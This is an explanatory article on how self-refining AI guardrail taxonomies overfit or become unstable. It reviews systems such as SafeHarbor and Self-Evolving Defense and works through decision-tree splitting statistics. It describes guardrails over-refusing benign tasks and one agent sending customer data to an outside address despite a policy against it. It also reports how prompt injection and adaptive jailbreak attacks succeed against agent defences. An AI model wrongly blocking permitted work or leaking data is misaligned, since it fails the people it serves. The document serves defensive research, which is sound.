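# Overfitting and instability in safety taxonomies that refine themselves from data

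## What a self-refining safety taxonomy is and how it can fail

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, running code or changing files. A guardrail is a separate check that allows or blocks an agent's inputs, actions or outputs. Many guardrails use a taxonomy, an organised set of harm categories, usually a tree that runs from broad headings to narrow ones. The narrowest categories are called leaves, and each holds a specific rule. In a self-refining taxonomy, software revises part of the tree as new cases arrive, with or without a person's approval.

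Guardrails make two kinds of error. A missed harm is a harmful action that the guardrail allows, and a false block is a permitted action that it stops. Both are more serious with agents than with chatbots. A wrong "allow" can leak private information or authorise an unsafe action, while a wrong refusal holds up legitimate work, according to *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Google method for adapting guardrails after release.

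An allow-or-block verdict is enough to stop an action, but categories help with the work around the verdict. The category determines which rule applies. It can also determine the response, such as blocking the action outright, asking for confirmation, or alerting the security team. Categories also let managers count incidents by type and let an auditor who doubts a rule find every case the guardrail decided under it. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a guardrail model from Alibaba, returns a category and a confidence score with each judgment, plus a written explanation on request, so that operators can set thresholds and reviewers can trace a decision. It also separates recognising a risk from deciding what to block, so two products may agree that a message contains unlicensed financial advice and still treat it differently.

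### What can change

Three parts of a guardrail can change, and people often confuse them: the category tree, the wording of the rules, and the classifier's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which describes an early guardrail model from Meta, separates the tree from the wording. Its taxonomy lists the kinds of risk, and its guidelines define what is and isn't allowed within each kind.

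A system can refine its safety rules without a category tree. The system in *AIR* (2026) adds or rewrites a guardrail rule after each incident. In a trial with 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 in the first round, which had no rules, to 6 in the second and none in the third, by which point the system had settled on nine rules. Such a drop is good evidence only if the later rounds include tasks that the rules did not come from.

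Refinement can also change a classifier's weights. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter classifier that the security company Sangfor uses as a guardrail. When staff confirm a new threat, the system generates about 4,000 training examples and retrains the classifier on them.

A new tree changes the headings under which the company files everything. Rewording a rule keeps those headings but moves the line between harmful and permitted content. Retraining can change verdicts in categories that nobody meant to touch, without changing the written taxonomy. A log that tracks only the tree will therefore miss many of the changes that affect users.

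### Who writes the categories

The simplest arrangement is a fixed taxonomy, which the developer writes before release. Llama Guard started from one with six categories, including violence and hate, criminal planning, and self-harm. The list was part of each prompt, so an operator could replace it. To teach the model to judge only by the categories it was given, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the category that a training example violated and changed the example's label to "safe". They then tested the model on a dataset that OpenAI had labelled under different categories. Llama Guard's area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.837 with its own list and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding a few examples per category to OpenAI's list raised it to 0.872.

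Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) argue against fixed lists in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, using the example of Roblox, a gaming platform with many young users. Talk about dating may be fine in a product for adults but out of place in one for children. Roblox's 25 categories include some that general-purpose lists tend to lack, such as soliciting donations and directing users off the platform. On Roblox's own test set, its model had an F1 score of 79.6%, compared with 3.5% for the later Llama Guard 3. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the model flags.

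That gap is weaker evidence for taxonomies that the operator supplies at run time than it first appears, because much of it seems to come from the model's practice on policies like Roblox's, and less from an ability to read and apply any policy. In the same work, Nandwana and colleagues retrained their model without the synthetic examples that a language model had written from a policy document, and the score fell to 20.3%.

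*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) measured that ability directly in a guardrail from Ant Group for conversations with text and images. The guardrail comes with a default tree of 8 broad dimensions, 27 categories and more than 80 fine-grained risks, and operators can add, narrow or remove rules with each request. It returns a verdict and the rule that triggered it. On 2,000 examples with altered rules, SingGuard's most careful mode reached an accuracy of 0.74, against 0.65 for a general model of similar size. It did less well where a new rule banned content that the default policy permitted, catching 57% of cases against the general model's 38%. An operator who adds a ban should therefore still expect it to miss more than four violations in ten. Where the altered policy no longer covered a risk, SingGuard did slightly worse than the general model, at 0.72 against 0.74.

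Operator-supplied rules also require the operator to anticipate risks. SingGuard may label a risk safe if no active rule covers it, and Bai and colleagues warn that ambiguous or conflicting rules can produce inconsistent judgments. Llama Guard, Roblox's model and SingGuard mainly screen conversations, so their figures are only a reason for caution about agent guardrails.

A taxonomy revised from data tries to remove this burden by deriving its categories from cases. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a guardrail that names new risk categories as it runs and writes small checking programs for them. When Yang and colleagues replaced this discovery step with predefined categories, F1 on one benchmark of agent behaviour fell from 0.91 to 0.64. Most of the loss was in precision, the share of flagged cases that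 were really unsafe, which fell from 0.90 to 0.54. This is the best argument here for letting categories change, but EVOLVE was designed around the step they removed, and a guardrail designed for a fixed list might lose less. *SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) and *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describe systems that also learn rules from cases and arrange them as a tree.

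### An office agent

Suppose a company has an agent that reads documents, writes email and shares files for its staff. The agent's guardrail has one category for leaks, "sends company data outside". Reviewers have labelled 600 actions in this category, 240 as harmful and 360 as permitted. A "reviewed action" is any action with one of these labels.

One rule for the whole category serves the company badly. If the rule blocks everything, staff lose 360 legitimate actions, and if it allows everything, 240 harmful ones go through. The obvious remedy is a split, which divides one category into narrower ones by a stated distinction. (The reverse is a merge, which joins two categories or folds a new case into an existing one.)

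One candidate distinction is whether the recipient is new, meaning nobody at the company has written to that address before. This could plausibly matter, since someone stealing data will often want it sent to an address outside the company's usual contacts. Another candidate is whether the message was sent on a Friday. It is hard to think of a reason why that should matter, but harmful messages might still cluster on Fridays in this batch, perhaps because a single bad incident happened on one.

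### Overfitting

Overfitting means fitting accidental patterns in the examples at hand, which makes performance on new examples worse. Suppose the software adopts the Friday split, with a strict rule for Fridays and a looser one for the other days. The guardrail makes fewer mistakes on the 600 reviewed actions, but the next month the Friday pattern is gone. The strict rule then stops ordinary invoices on Fridays, and the looser rule lets a leak through on a Tuesday.

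The original 600 actions would not have exposed the problem, because the software chose the split to fit them. The company has to test the revision on held-out examples, which are reviewed actions that it sets aside and uses only for testing.

Rules written in plain language can overfit just as trees can. The system in *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) passes failures in batches to the language model that writes its new defences, partly to steer the model towards properties that several failures share rather than repairs that fit a single recorded run. Batching helps if the failures in a batch differ from one another. A batch of similar failures from a single day would still lead the model to overfit.

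### Instability

Instability is a separate fault, in which the categories or decisions change so often, or on such slight grounds, that this quarter's records are no longer comparable with last quarter's. It has two measures, and a taxonomy can do well on one and badly on the other. Structural stability is how well the categories stay the same when the examples, or their order, change slightly. Verdict churn is the share of cases on which two versions of the guardrail, given the same cases, make different allow-or-block decisions.

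A tree can reorganise completely without changing any verdict. Suppose the company wants to block a message only when the recipient is new and the file is confidential. One tree divides messages by recipient first, then divides those sent to new recipients by type of file. Another divides messages by type of file first, then divides those with confidential files by recipient. Both trees block the same messages. But a message that sends an ordinary file to a known recipient is counted under "known recipient" in the first tree and "ordinary file" in the second, so a manager who compares category counts from before and after a switch between them will see an apparent shift in behaviour even if behaviour stayed the same.

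In practice, many different decision trees often score almost equally well on the same data. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, collected all the small trees that scored close to the best on each of several data sets. On one, about whether released prisoners are arrested again, they found about 12,800 trees on average, but only about 2,100 different ways of deciding. On another, about whether people accept a coupon, they found 666 trees and 55 ways of deciding. An algorithm that picks one of these trees picks its structure more or less arbitrarily, and a few new examples could change which one it picks.

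*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) shows that a program can check in polynomial time whether two ordinary decision trees always agree, so the running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the trees. The check relies on each branch testing a definite feature. Many guardrail categories are instead sentences that a language model interprets. No such proof is available for those, so the company has to run both versions on the same cases and count the disagreements. Even equivalent trees can behave differently when information is missing. If the guardrail cannot tell whether a recipient is new, a tree that checks the recipient first cannot reach a decision, while a tree that checks the file first can still clear an ordinary document.

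The order in which data arrives is another source of instability. Kim and colleagues argue that a guardrail which only appends rules builds up overlapping ones and depends increasingly on the order in which reports arrived. Yang and colleagues tested EVOLVE with hard cases first, with easy cases first and in random order, and all three runs ended with similar accuracy and a similar number of categories. This result is reassuring about accuracy but is weaker evidence of structural stability, because two runs can produce the same number of categories with different boundaries.

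A stable tree can still be wrong. If the company keeps the Friday split for a year and changes nothing else, verdict churn is zero, but the guardrail keeps blocking invoices every Friday. Churn is not always bad, because a revision can only correct a wrong verdict by changing it. Overfitting and instability do tend to occur together, because accidental patterns differ from one batch of data to the next, so software that splits on Fridays in March may well split on long attachments in April.

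### Why the problem is hard

Each split divides the reviewed actions, so even with six hundred of them, a leaf a few splits down the tree may rest on only a handful. Published data sets also have few examples in some categories. Llama Guard's had nearly 14,000 labelled items but only 89 prompts about self-harm, and Inan and colleagues set aside a quarter of the data for evaluation. Roblox's test set has 2,872 examples, but seven of its categories have five or fewer. The reviewed actions may also be less independent than they look, if dozens come from one employee or one incident.

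A new rule can look reliable only because few cases have tested it. A rule that has been right in its only case has the same perfect record as one that has been right in a hundred. Kim and colleagues design their method around this difference in the amount of evidence, and hold back a broad rule until enough cases support it. Labels can also be wrong, because users disagree with one another, blame the wrong thing for a failure, or report a preference as a safety concern. In a leaf with five actions, one wrong label can reverse the rule.

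Having more candidate distinctions makes this worse. Besides the recipient and the weekday, the software could try the hour, the message length, the attachment type, the sender's department, or any phrase a language model suggests. Each useless candidate has a small chance of matching the labels by luck. With enough of them, at least one probably will, and a search for the best match will tend to find it. A reviewer can easily reject the Friday split because it is plainly arbitrary, but would find a lucky distinction much harder to reject if a language model gave it a sensible name and a fluent justification.

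Le and colleagues point out that an attacker can revise an attempt after each failure, while a static defence does not change. This is a reason to update the taxonomy, but it also makes the evidence for an update less reliable, because past attacks are not a fair sample of future ones. Even the sensible distinction can become less reliable if attackers find ways to work through recipients the company already knows. Harmless changes have a similar effect. When the company takes on a dozen new clients, for example, messages to new recipients become routine. Such shifts are called concept drift, a change over time in the cases that arrive or in which of them count as harmful.

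Drift and overfitting can both make a split that did well on old cases do badly on new ones, but they need different remedies. An overfitted split should never have been made, whereas a split outdated by drift was right for its time, and the decisions made under it may still stand. Sangfor leaves a related judgment to people. According to Ming and colleagues, software groups unfamiliar traffic into clusters, and a cluster goes to the security staff only once it has at least 30 members. The staff then decide whether it marks a new kind of harm, benign drift or noise. The threshold spares them many false alarms, but a new harm that appears in only twenty conversations will not reach them this way.

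## Choosing how the guardrail may change its categories

Before a company lets its guardrail revise its own categories, it has to decide who or what makes each kind of change. At Sangfor, security staff judge whether a cluster of unfamiliar traffic is a new kind of harm. Other guardrails leave that judgment to software, usually a mix of numerical thresholds and language models. A threshold, such as a minimum similarity between a new case and an existing category, gives the same answer for the same inputs, but it reflects only what the similarity score captures. A language model can take an action's purpose into account and write a rule about it, but a small change in wording may change its answer.

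### SafeHarbor: numbers place the case, a model writes the rule

SafeHarbor's tree has clusters of similar harmful cases at the top, which only guide the search for a relevant rule. The rules are in the leaves below, and each leaf pairs a prohibition with an exemption for legitimate actions that look similar. For example, one leaf forbids unauthorised copying of private files but exempts backing up a work document.

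Liu and colleagues built the tree from a dataset with 4,956 harmful examples and 13,793 harmless ones. A language model rewrote harmful examples to disguise their purpose, so that the rules would also cover less obvious attacks. For each harmful case, the software then goes through these steps:

1. It converts the case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and finds the nearest cluster.
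2. It retrieves the three harmless examples closest to the case. A language model writes a prohibition that covers the harmful case and an exemption that covers the harmless ones.
3. If the case is too far from the nearest cluster, it starts a new cluster with that pair of rules.
4. If the case is close to the cluster but scores as novel enough on an entropy-based measure, it starts a new leaf there.
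5. Otherwise, a language model combines the new pair of rules with the pair in the nearest leaf.

Suppose the office agent's guardrail has a cluster for leaks, with one leaf about payroll files, and the agent emails a customer list to a stranger. If the case scores just above the novelty threshold, the guardrail creates a new leaf for it; if it scores just below, the guardrail merges it into the payroll leaf, which becomes a broader rule covering payroll and customer data. Both versions of the taxonomy may block the same messages at first, but they will produce different incident counts.

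SafeHarbor immediately allows any request that scores as clearly harmless. For other requests, a language model uses the closest prohibitions and exemptions to reach a verdict. The model also has standing instructions that describe the user as an authorised administrator and favour helpfulness in ambiguous cases. A company could change verdicts in every category by editing those instructions, without changing the tree.

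Liu and colleagues tested SafeHarbor on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks and benign counterparts. With GPT-4o as the agent, SafeHarbor raised refusals of harmful requests from 58.0% to 93.2% and cut refusals of benign ones from 50.0% to 25.0%. The benefit was smaller with GPT-5, where refusals of harmful requests rose from 69.3% to 84.9% but refusals of benign ones doubled from 2.8% to 5.6%.

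The rules can also make a cautious judge too lenient. In a separate test of the judging step, GPT-4o without the rules wrongly refused 42.3% of benign cases and missed 1.4% of attacks. With the rules, it wrongly refused 12.0% of benign cases but missed 9.1% of attacks. A company that mainly fears leaks might prefer the judge without the rules.

To find out which parts matter, Liu and colleagues removed them one at a time, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B as the agent.

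| Version | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 21.6% | 0.0% |
| Full SafeHarbor | 89.2% | 9.1% |
| Flat list of rules, no tree | 48.9% | 37.3% |
| No exemptions | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| No disguised attacks in the training cases | 92.0% | 25.0% |
| No language-model verdict | 67.6% | 6.4% |
| No small network that scores risk | 85.2% | 9.1% |

Removing the tree reduced performance the most. The gap between the two refusal rates, a rough measure of how well the guardrail tells harmful requests from benign ones, fell from 80.1 percentage points to 11.6. With no defence the gap was 21.6 points, so by this measure the flat list was worse than no rules. This is probably because a flat search finds the wrong rules. In a comparison of search methods, Liu and colleagues classed as noise 78.1% of what a standard flat search retrieved, against 25.8% for SafeHarbor.

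Le and colleagues, a rival team, got a less favourable result when they ran SafeHarbor on the newer model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using the released tree without letting it grow. SafeHarbor cut the harm score on AgentHarm from 42.6% to 1.6%, but the score on benign tasks also fell, from 67.3% to 41.8%. For agents that manage customer records, success on benign tasks fell from 87.1% to 39.4%. A tree that suits one model and set of tasks may therefore block far too much on another, so a company should test a tree built elsewhere on its own tasks before relying on it.

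### Self-Evolving Defense: a model makes most of the decisions

Self-Evolving Defense starts with no categories and grows a tree from the agent's failures. It works mainly by adding written policies to the agent's own instructions, so the agent itself has to refuse. In some tests a separate check also screens each action before it runs. The learning happens after each task:

1. A judge, which is a language model with its own prompt, reads the full record of the task and labels it harmful or not. The system keeps only the harmful records.
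2. For each harmful record, a language model writes up to three policies. A policy states when it applies, which signs to look for and how to respond.
3. An organiser compares the name of each new policy with the names already in the tree. If none is similar enough, the policy becomes a new top-level rule.
4. If some names are similar, a language model chooses where the policy goes. It can merge a duplicate into an existing policy, promote a broader policy to sit above an existing one, group the policy with related ones under a general rule, or add it at the top level.

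The upper levels do more here than in SafeHarbor because every parent is itself a policy. A parent can catch a variant of an attack that the narrower policies below it all miss, but it can also block legitimate actions that they would all allow. When the organiser widens a parent, the change may affect decisions well beyond the case that prompted it. Le and colleagues include one protection against needless rewriting. If a parent already covers a new policy, the system leaves the parent's text unchanged.

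Self-Evolving Defense works well, especially on models that are easy to attack. Prompt injection, a common attack on agents, hides instructions in content that the agent reads. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the system cut the success rate of these attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 49.0% to 0.42%, with no loss on ordinary tasks. For the customer-records agents, the rate fell from 86.7% to 21.5%, while success on benign tasks fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%. Kimi K3, a stronger model, had less room for improvement. AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that adapts to the defence, succeeded 19.4% of the time without the system and 10.4% with it.

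Better categories would not prevent every remaining failure. In one customer-records task, the agent sent customer feedback to an outside address even though its instructions included a relevant policy. The agent failed to apply that policy correctly, so splitting the category further would not have helped.

Le and colleagues also tested the system on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, adding one part at a time. The figures below are attack success rates on AutoDAN-Turbo, X-Teaming (a second adaptive attack), and RedCode (a test of risky code execution).

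| Version | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming | RedCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.0% | 50.0% | 95.6% |
| Recall of past attacks | 42.3% | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Recall plus written policies | 28.1% | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Policies arranged in a tree | 17.8% | 7.8% | 11.3% |

The tree lowers attack success on all three tests, but most of the reduction comes from an earlier step, showing the agent records of past attacks. That step accounts for 70% of the total reduction on AutoDAN-Turbo, 72% on X-Teaming and 83% on RedCode, while the tree accounts for 13%, 15% and 3%. These shares depend partly on the order in which Le and colleagues added the parts. Still, a company whose guardrail has no records of past incidents would probably gain more from adding them than from perfecting a hierarchy.

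The comparison also leaves out false blocks. A broad parent policy could lower attack success by making the agent refuse more often, and attack success alone cannot rule that out. The complete system does well on benign tasks, which is some reassurance, but those results do not isolate the effect of the tree.

### AGrail and SafeCoEvo: fixed headings, changing contents

A company can also fix the broad headings and let software change only what is under them. The guardrail in *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) works this way. Its three default categories cover the integrity, confidentiality and availability of information, and an operator can supply others. Under these headings, it stores specific safety checks for each kind of action. For instance, before an agent moves a file, a check might test whether the move would overwrite another file.

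AGrail maintains its checks with two copies of the same language model, an Analyzer and an Executor. When an action resembles an earlier one, the Analyzer retrieves the stored checks and revises, merges or adds to them. The Executor then deletes any that seem redundant, wrong or too strict, and runs the rest. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AGrail stopped every prompt injection in a test on operating-system tasks and allowed 95.6% of ordinary actions. But the Executor has no reviewed labels to test its judgments against, so it can delete a useful check by mistake.

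*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines quick changes to written rules with slow changes to a guard model's weights. After each task, a language model may edit five kinds of written guidance, but cannot add a sixth: general instructions, lessons from past cases, procedures, lessons about permissions, and advice on interpreting the guard's verdicts. The guard retrains only after 512 tasks. Over a run of 1,024 tasks, 28.4% ended in an unsafe outcome when nothing changed, 18.0% when only the written rules changed, and 14.0% when the guard also retrained. The shares of tasks completed in these three setups were 43.8%, 75.2% and 76.1%.

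The benefit on held-out cases depended on the type of risk. The evolved rules cut unsafe outcomes from 20% to zero in 200 cases involving deliberate attacks. In 100 cases from a more general safety benchmark, unsafe outcomes rose from 17% with the original rules to 23% with the evolved ones. That difference of six cases could be chance, but there is no sign that the improvement extended to these cases.

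SafeCoEvo also clearly shows overfitting in the guard's weights. On a separate validation set, unsafe outcomes fell from 18.5% before training to 6.6% after the thirteenth pass through the training data, then rose again even though the training error stayed low. Cheng and colleagues saw this by testing each version on cases outside the training data. The written rules get no such test, and the software checks only that an edit has the right structure before it takes effect.

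### Where each design can go wrong

All four systems can run without a person approving individual changes. People still influence the result through the choices they make beforehand.

| System | What numbers decide | What language models decide | What people set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeHarbor | Whether a case starts a cluster, starts a leaf or refines one | Wording of rules, and verdicts on unclear requests | Thresholds and labelled cases |
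| Self-Evolving Defense | Whether a policy is unlike all existing ones | Whether a task was harmful, wording of policies, and most placements | Thresholds and the judge's instructions |
| AGrail | Which past actions are similar | Which checks to write, merge or delete | Broad categories |
| SafeCoEvo | When the guard retrains, and which version to keep | Which guidance to edit, and how | The five kinds of guidance |

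**Thresholds.** In SafeHarbor, a case just below the similarity threshold starts a new cluster, while an almost identical case just above it joins an old one. The software compares later cases with the resulting clusters, so a small difference in similarity can have lasting effects. Liu and colleagues chose their thresholds by experiment, and values that suit their data may not suit a company's email. The right threshold also depends on the embedding model. Replacing that model changes every similarity score, so a company should treat an upgrade as a change to the taxonomy even if nobody has edited a category.

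Self-Evolving Defense also compares only the names of policies at this step, so a language model could create a duplicate at the top of the tree by giving a familiar failure an unusual name.

A judge's mistake can become a rule that affects many later tasks. Le and colleagues saw this with benign tasks containing a step that looked harmful by itself, such as paying an investigator through a dark-web service. The judge labelled these tasks harmful, and the resulting policies blocked similar benign tasks. One wrong label could also create more than one bad rule, since 11 harmful records produced 14 policies on the harmful half of AgentHarm.

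Language models can also label near-identical actions differently. Le and colleagues describe two code changes that added similar log messages. The benchmark's grader called one vulnerable and the other safe. If a judge did the same, only the change it called vulnerable would lead to a new policy.

Self-Evolving Defense has few ways to detect that a policy is too strict. It discards the records of benign and refused tasks, so a wrongful refusal does not count against the policy that caused it. The system does rewrite policies with a low recorded success rate, but if "success" means only that no harm occurred, a policy that blocks everything would score perfectly.

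Harmless examples are a partial remedy for excessive caution. SafeHarbor uses them to write its exemptions, and removing those exemptions raised its refusal rate on benign requests from 9.1% to 25.0%. SafeCoEvo uses feedback on both whether the agent completed its task and whether it caused harm, so it can count excessive caution as a failure. Both systems rely on a benchmark or dataset for these labels. A company would need reviewers to provide them, including for actions that the guardrail blocked.

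Even when every label is correct, repeated merging can change what a rule means. SafeHarbor instructs the language model to merge two rules by keeping the more general prohibition and combining the exemptions from both. The printed instructions include only the text of the rules, not the cases behind them.

Suppose one leaf prohibits sending payroll files to new recipients but exempts payslips sent to the employee concerned. A second leaf prohibits sending company files outside the company but exempts files that a client has requested. The merged leaf would prohibit sending company files outside and keep both exemptions. A payroll file requested by a client would then appear to be exempt, although the original payroll rule would have blocked it. The merged rule reads sensibly, so a reviewer who saw only its text could easily miss the gap. A test on the original payroll cases would be more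 likely to find it, if one of them involved a client.

The other systems can have similar problems. The organiser in Self-Evolving Defense may widen a parent policy as related policies join it, and AGrail may revise a check each time a similar action appears. SafeCoEvo instructs the language model to add a new procedure only when it has evidence from at least three separate tasks, which should prevent some hasty rules. But the structural check would not catch a model that ignored this instruction.

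### A useful hierarchy may still be unstable

The experiments on SafeHarbor and Self-Evolving Defense show that a tree can work better than a loose collection of rules. They don't test whether slightly different cases would produce the same tree. A tree helps SafeHarbor by narrowing the search to relevant rules. The office company's recipient-first and file-first trees might do that equally well, so a guardrail could keep this benefit even while switching between them.

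Liu and colleagues set their rule-writing model to choose the most probable word each time, so the same cases in the same order should produce the same rules. The taxonomy could still be unstable, because moving one case earlier could change which leaf it joins, that leaf's text, and where later cases go.

AGrail's tests come closer to measuring stability. Luo and colleagues shuffled the order of the cases three times. Average accuracy was 99.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a spread of 1.2 points) and 72.8% with the weaker GPT-4o-mini (a spread of 8.3 points). Moving to a cheaper model may therefore make a guardrail more sensitive to the order of incidents.

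In another test, Luo and colleagues started AGrail from three different sets of irrelevant and redundant checks and had it process the same action repeatedly. After four rounds, the three sets had become more than 98% similar in wording. This is encouraging evidence of structural stability, but the test used only a single action under fixed headings. Growing a tree also requires deciding which actions belong together, which the test does not cover.

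To test a growing tree, the company could build it several times from the same reviewed actions in different orders. It could then measure how often two actions that share a leaf in one tree also share a leaf in another, and how often the trees give different verdicts on held-out examples. If the leaves vary but the verdicts agree, the main problem is with reporting. If the verdicts vary too, the order of past incidents is affecting whose messages the guardrail blocks.

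### What the office company could allow

It would be sensible to start by fixing the headings that managers use in their reports and letting software propose subcategories beneath them. A new kind of harm may fit none of these headings, however, and EVOLVE's loss of accuracy with predefined categories suggests that this problem can be serious. The company could add a heading for unclassified cases and have staff review it regularly, so that new headings can still be added, but not suddenly.

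A person should approve changes to a parent policy or an exemption, because they can affect far more than the latest incident. The workload can be manageable. In one of Le and colleagues' coding tests of Self-Evolving Defense, the judge labelled 96 of the 1,424 recorded tasks harmful. At three policies per harmful record, the system could have proposed at most 288, and it ended with 23. A reviewer could read 288 proposals, although checking each against past cases would take longer.

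Waiting for approval also gives an attack time to succeed again. The company could let the software immediately add a narrow block with an expiry date while a person decides whether the case justifies a permanent change. This borrows SafeCoEvo's combination of fast and slow updates, but leaves the slow ones to a reviewer who can see both the harmful case and the legitimate work that a broader rule would block.

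## Deciding when the evidence justifies a new category

SafeHarbor starts a new leaf when a case's novelty score is high enough, and Self-Evolving Defense leaves most placements to a language model. Neither system checks how many labelled cases support the distinction. Research on decision trees includes ways to check this, and it gives a rough idea of how much evidence the office company needs before it splits its category for leaks.

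### Measuring what a distinction adds

The usual measure is information gain, the fall in uncertainty about the label, in bits, that a distinction brings. Uncertainty here means entropy. If a share p of the actions in a category is harmful, the entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when half the actions are harmful, because the label is then as hard to guess as a coin toss. It is zero when every action has the same label. The company calculates the gain from a distinction by taking the entropy of the whole category and subtracting the average entropy of the resulting groups, weighted by group size.

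Suppose the company compares two distinctions: whether the recipient is new, and whether the message mentions a project code.

| Group | Actions | Harmful | Share harmful | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole category | 600 | 240 | 40% | 0.971 |
| New recipient | 250 | 180 | 72% | 0.855 |
| Known recipient | 350 | 60 | 17% | 0.661 |
| Project code | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.000 |
| No project code | 500 | 190 | 38% | 0.958 |

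For the recipient, the average entropy is (250 × 0.855 + 350 × 0.661) / 600, or 0.742 bits, so the gain is 0.229. For the project code, the average is 0.965 and the gain is 0.006. The recipient's gain is larger by 0.223 bits.

The gain the company observes can never be negative, so even a useless distinction will nearly always show a small gain by luck. The difficulty is deciding how large the gain has to be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

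### Hoeffding trees

Domingos and Hulten (2000), in *Mining High-Speed Data Streams*, proposed a rule for this, which they built into a decision tree that learns from a stream of examples. Their Hoeffding tree, which takes its name from the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, grows as follows:

1. Each labelled example travels down the tree to a leaf. The software updates that leaf's counts of labels for every candidate distinction, and then discards the example.
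2. At intervals, the software computes the gain of each candidate. "No split" is also a candidate, with a gain of zero.
3. If the best candidate leads the runner-up by more than a margin ε, the software splits the leaf. The new leaves start with empty counts.

The margin is

ε = √(R² ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of examples at the leaf, and δ is the accepted probability of choosing the wrong distinction. R is the range of the measure, which is 1 bit when there are two labels. Domingos and Hulten mostly set δ to 10⁻⁷ in their experiments.

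At that setting, a lead of 0.223 bits requires 163 examples. The company has 600, which lowers the required margin to 0.116 bits, so the rule allows the recipient split.

Suppose the software tries to split the new-recipient group by weekday. Of 40 Friday actions, 34 were harmful (85%), compared with 146 of the other 210 (70%). By a standard chi-squared test, a gap this large would occur about 4.6% of the time if the weekday were irrelevant, which many researchers would accept as significant. But the split gains only 0.013 bits of information. The Hoeffding rule requires about 49,400 examples to prefer this split to no split, nearly 200 times as many as the group contains.

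Halving the lead quadruples the number of examples required, because that number depends on the inverse square of the lead. Tightening δ has a much smaller effect. Lowering it from 5% to one in ten million, a factor of 500,000, raises the number of examples the recipient split needs from 31 to 163. In one of Domingos and Hulten's tests, lowering δ from 1% to one in ten million produced a tree with about 30% fewer nodes and slightly better accuracy.

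Their system also has a tie rule, which can undo much of this protection. When two distinctions are almost equally good, waiting to find the better one wastes time, so the system splits on the current leader once ε falls below 0.05. With δ at one in ten million, that happens after 3,224 examples. If Friday were still leading at that point, the system would split on it, even though the main rule requires 49,400 examples.

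The tie rule can greatly affect a tree's size and accuracy. On one synthetic data set, Domingos and Hulten's tree had 65 nodes and 72.9% accuracy without the rule, and about 8,000 nodes and 86.9% accuracy with it. De Rosa and Cesa-Bianchi (2017), in *Confidence Decision Trees via Online and Active Learning for Streaming Data*, found that ties caused most of the splits in their experiments, and turned the rule off. The company could reasonably use a tie rule to choose between two distinctions that both clearly help, but not between a weak distinction and no split.

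Domingos and Hulten designed Hoeffding trees for streams of millions of records, where computing time and memory are scarcer than examples. In their synthetic tests, C4.5, a conventional tree learner that reuses each example at every level of the tree, was more accurate up to 25,000 examples. The Hoeffding tree became more accurate only after 100,000, when C4.5 had run out of memory. A company with 600 reviewed actions should keep and reuse them all. It can borrow the idea of waiting for a clear lead without the rest of the algorithm.

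### What 30 examples, or one, can settle

With 30 examples and δ set to one in ten million, the margin is 0.518 bits, more than twice the recipient's lead. If the company accepts a 5% risk, the margin is 0.2234 bits and the lead is 0.2230, so the split narrowly fails. One more example with the same proportions would be enough for the split to pass.

One example can't justify a split at either setting, because the largest possible gain is 1 bit and the margin would be 2.84 bits, or 1.22 bits at the 5% level. A single example also has only one label, so there is no uncertainty for a distinction to reduce.

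Choosing a verdict for an existing leaf takes less evidence than splitting it. De Rosa and Cesa-Bianchi explain that confidence in a leaf's majority label builds faster because there are so many possible splits to choose from. Suppose the company starts by treating every harm rate as equally likely. After one harmful action out of one, it can be 95% sure only that the leaf's true harm rate is above 22%. After ten out of ten, the figure is 76%, and after 30 out of 30 it is 91%. LiSA uses a similar lower bound to decide how far to rely on what it has learned.

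Thirty harmful actions can therefore support a strict rule for an existing leaf, but they may provide little evidence of where its boundary should be. If all 30 involved a new recipient and a large attachment and happened on a Friday, they would fit a boundary based on any one of those features equally well. To work out which boundary is right, the company needs permitted actions that have some of the features but not others. Sangfor's threshold of 30 cases avoids this problem because it only brings a cluster to the attention of staff.

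A single serious leak can still justify a narrow, temporary block, because the company can prevent a repeat before it knows which features made the action harmful.

### Why the formula is unreliable

The Hoeffding margin does not strictly apply to information gain, so it is not a true guarantee there. Rutkowski, Pietruczuk and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Decision trees for mining data streams based on the McDiarmid's bound* that Hoeffding's inequality covers sums and averages of independent numbers. Information gain is neither, because it depends on the proportions in the whole sample.

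Suppose a leaf has two actions, one harmful and one permitted, and someone tosses a coin for each. Half the time the two tosses differ, and the coin then separates the labels perfectly, for a gain of 1 bit. This exceeds the margin for two examples, which is 0.865 bits with δ at 5%. The rule would therefore split on the coin toss half the time, ten times the intended 5%.

*Correcting the Usage of the Hoeffding Inequality in Stream Mining* (Matuszyk, Krempl and Spiliopoulou, 2013) measured the problem in a less extreme case. It simulated a leaf with two candidate distinctions, one known to be better, and repeated the decision 100,000 times with the allowed error rate, δ, set to 5%. At most 5,000 decisions should have been wrong, but 25,738 were. With δ at 1%, 14,034 were wrong instead of at most 1,000.

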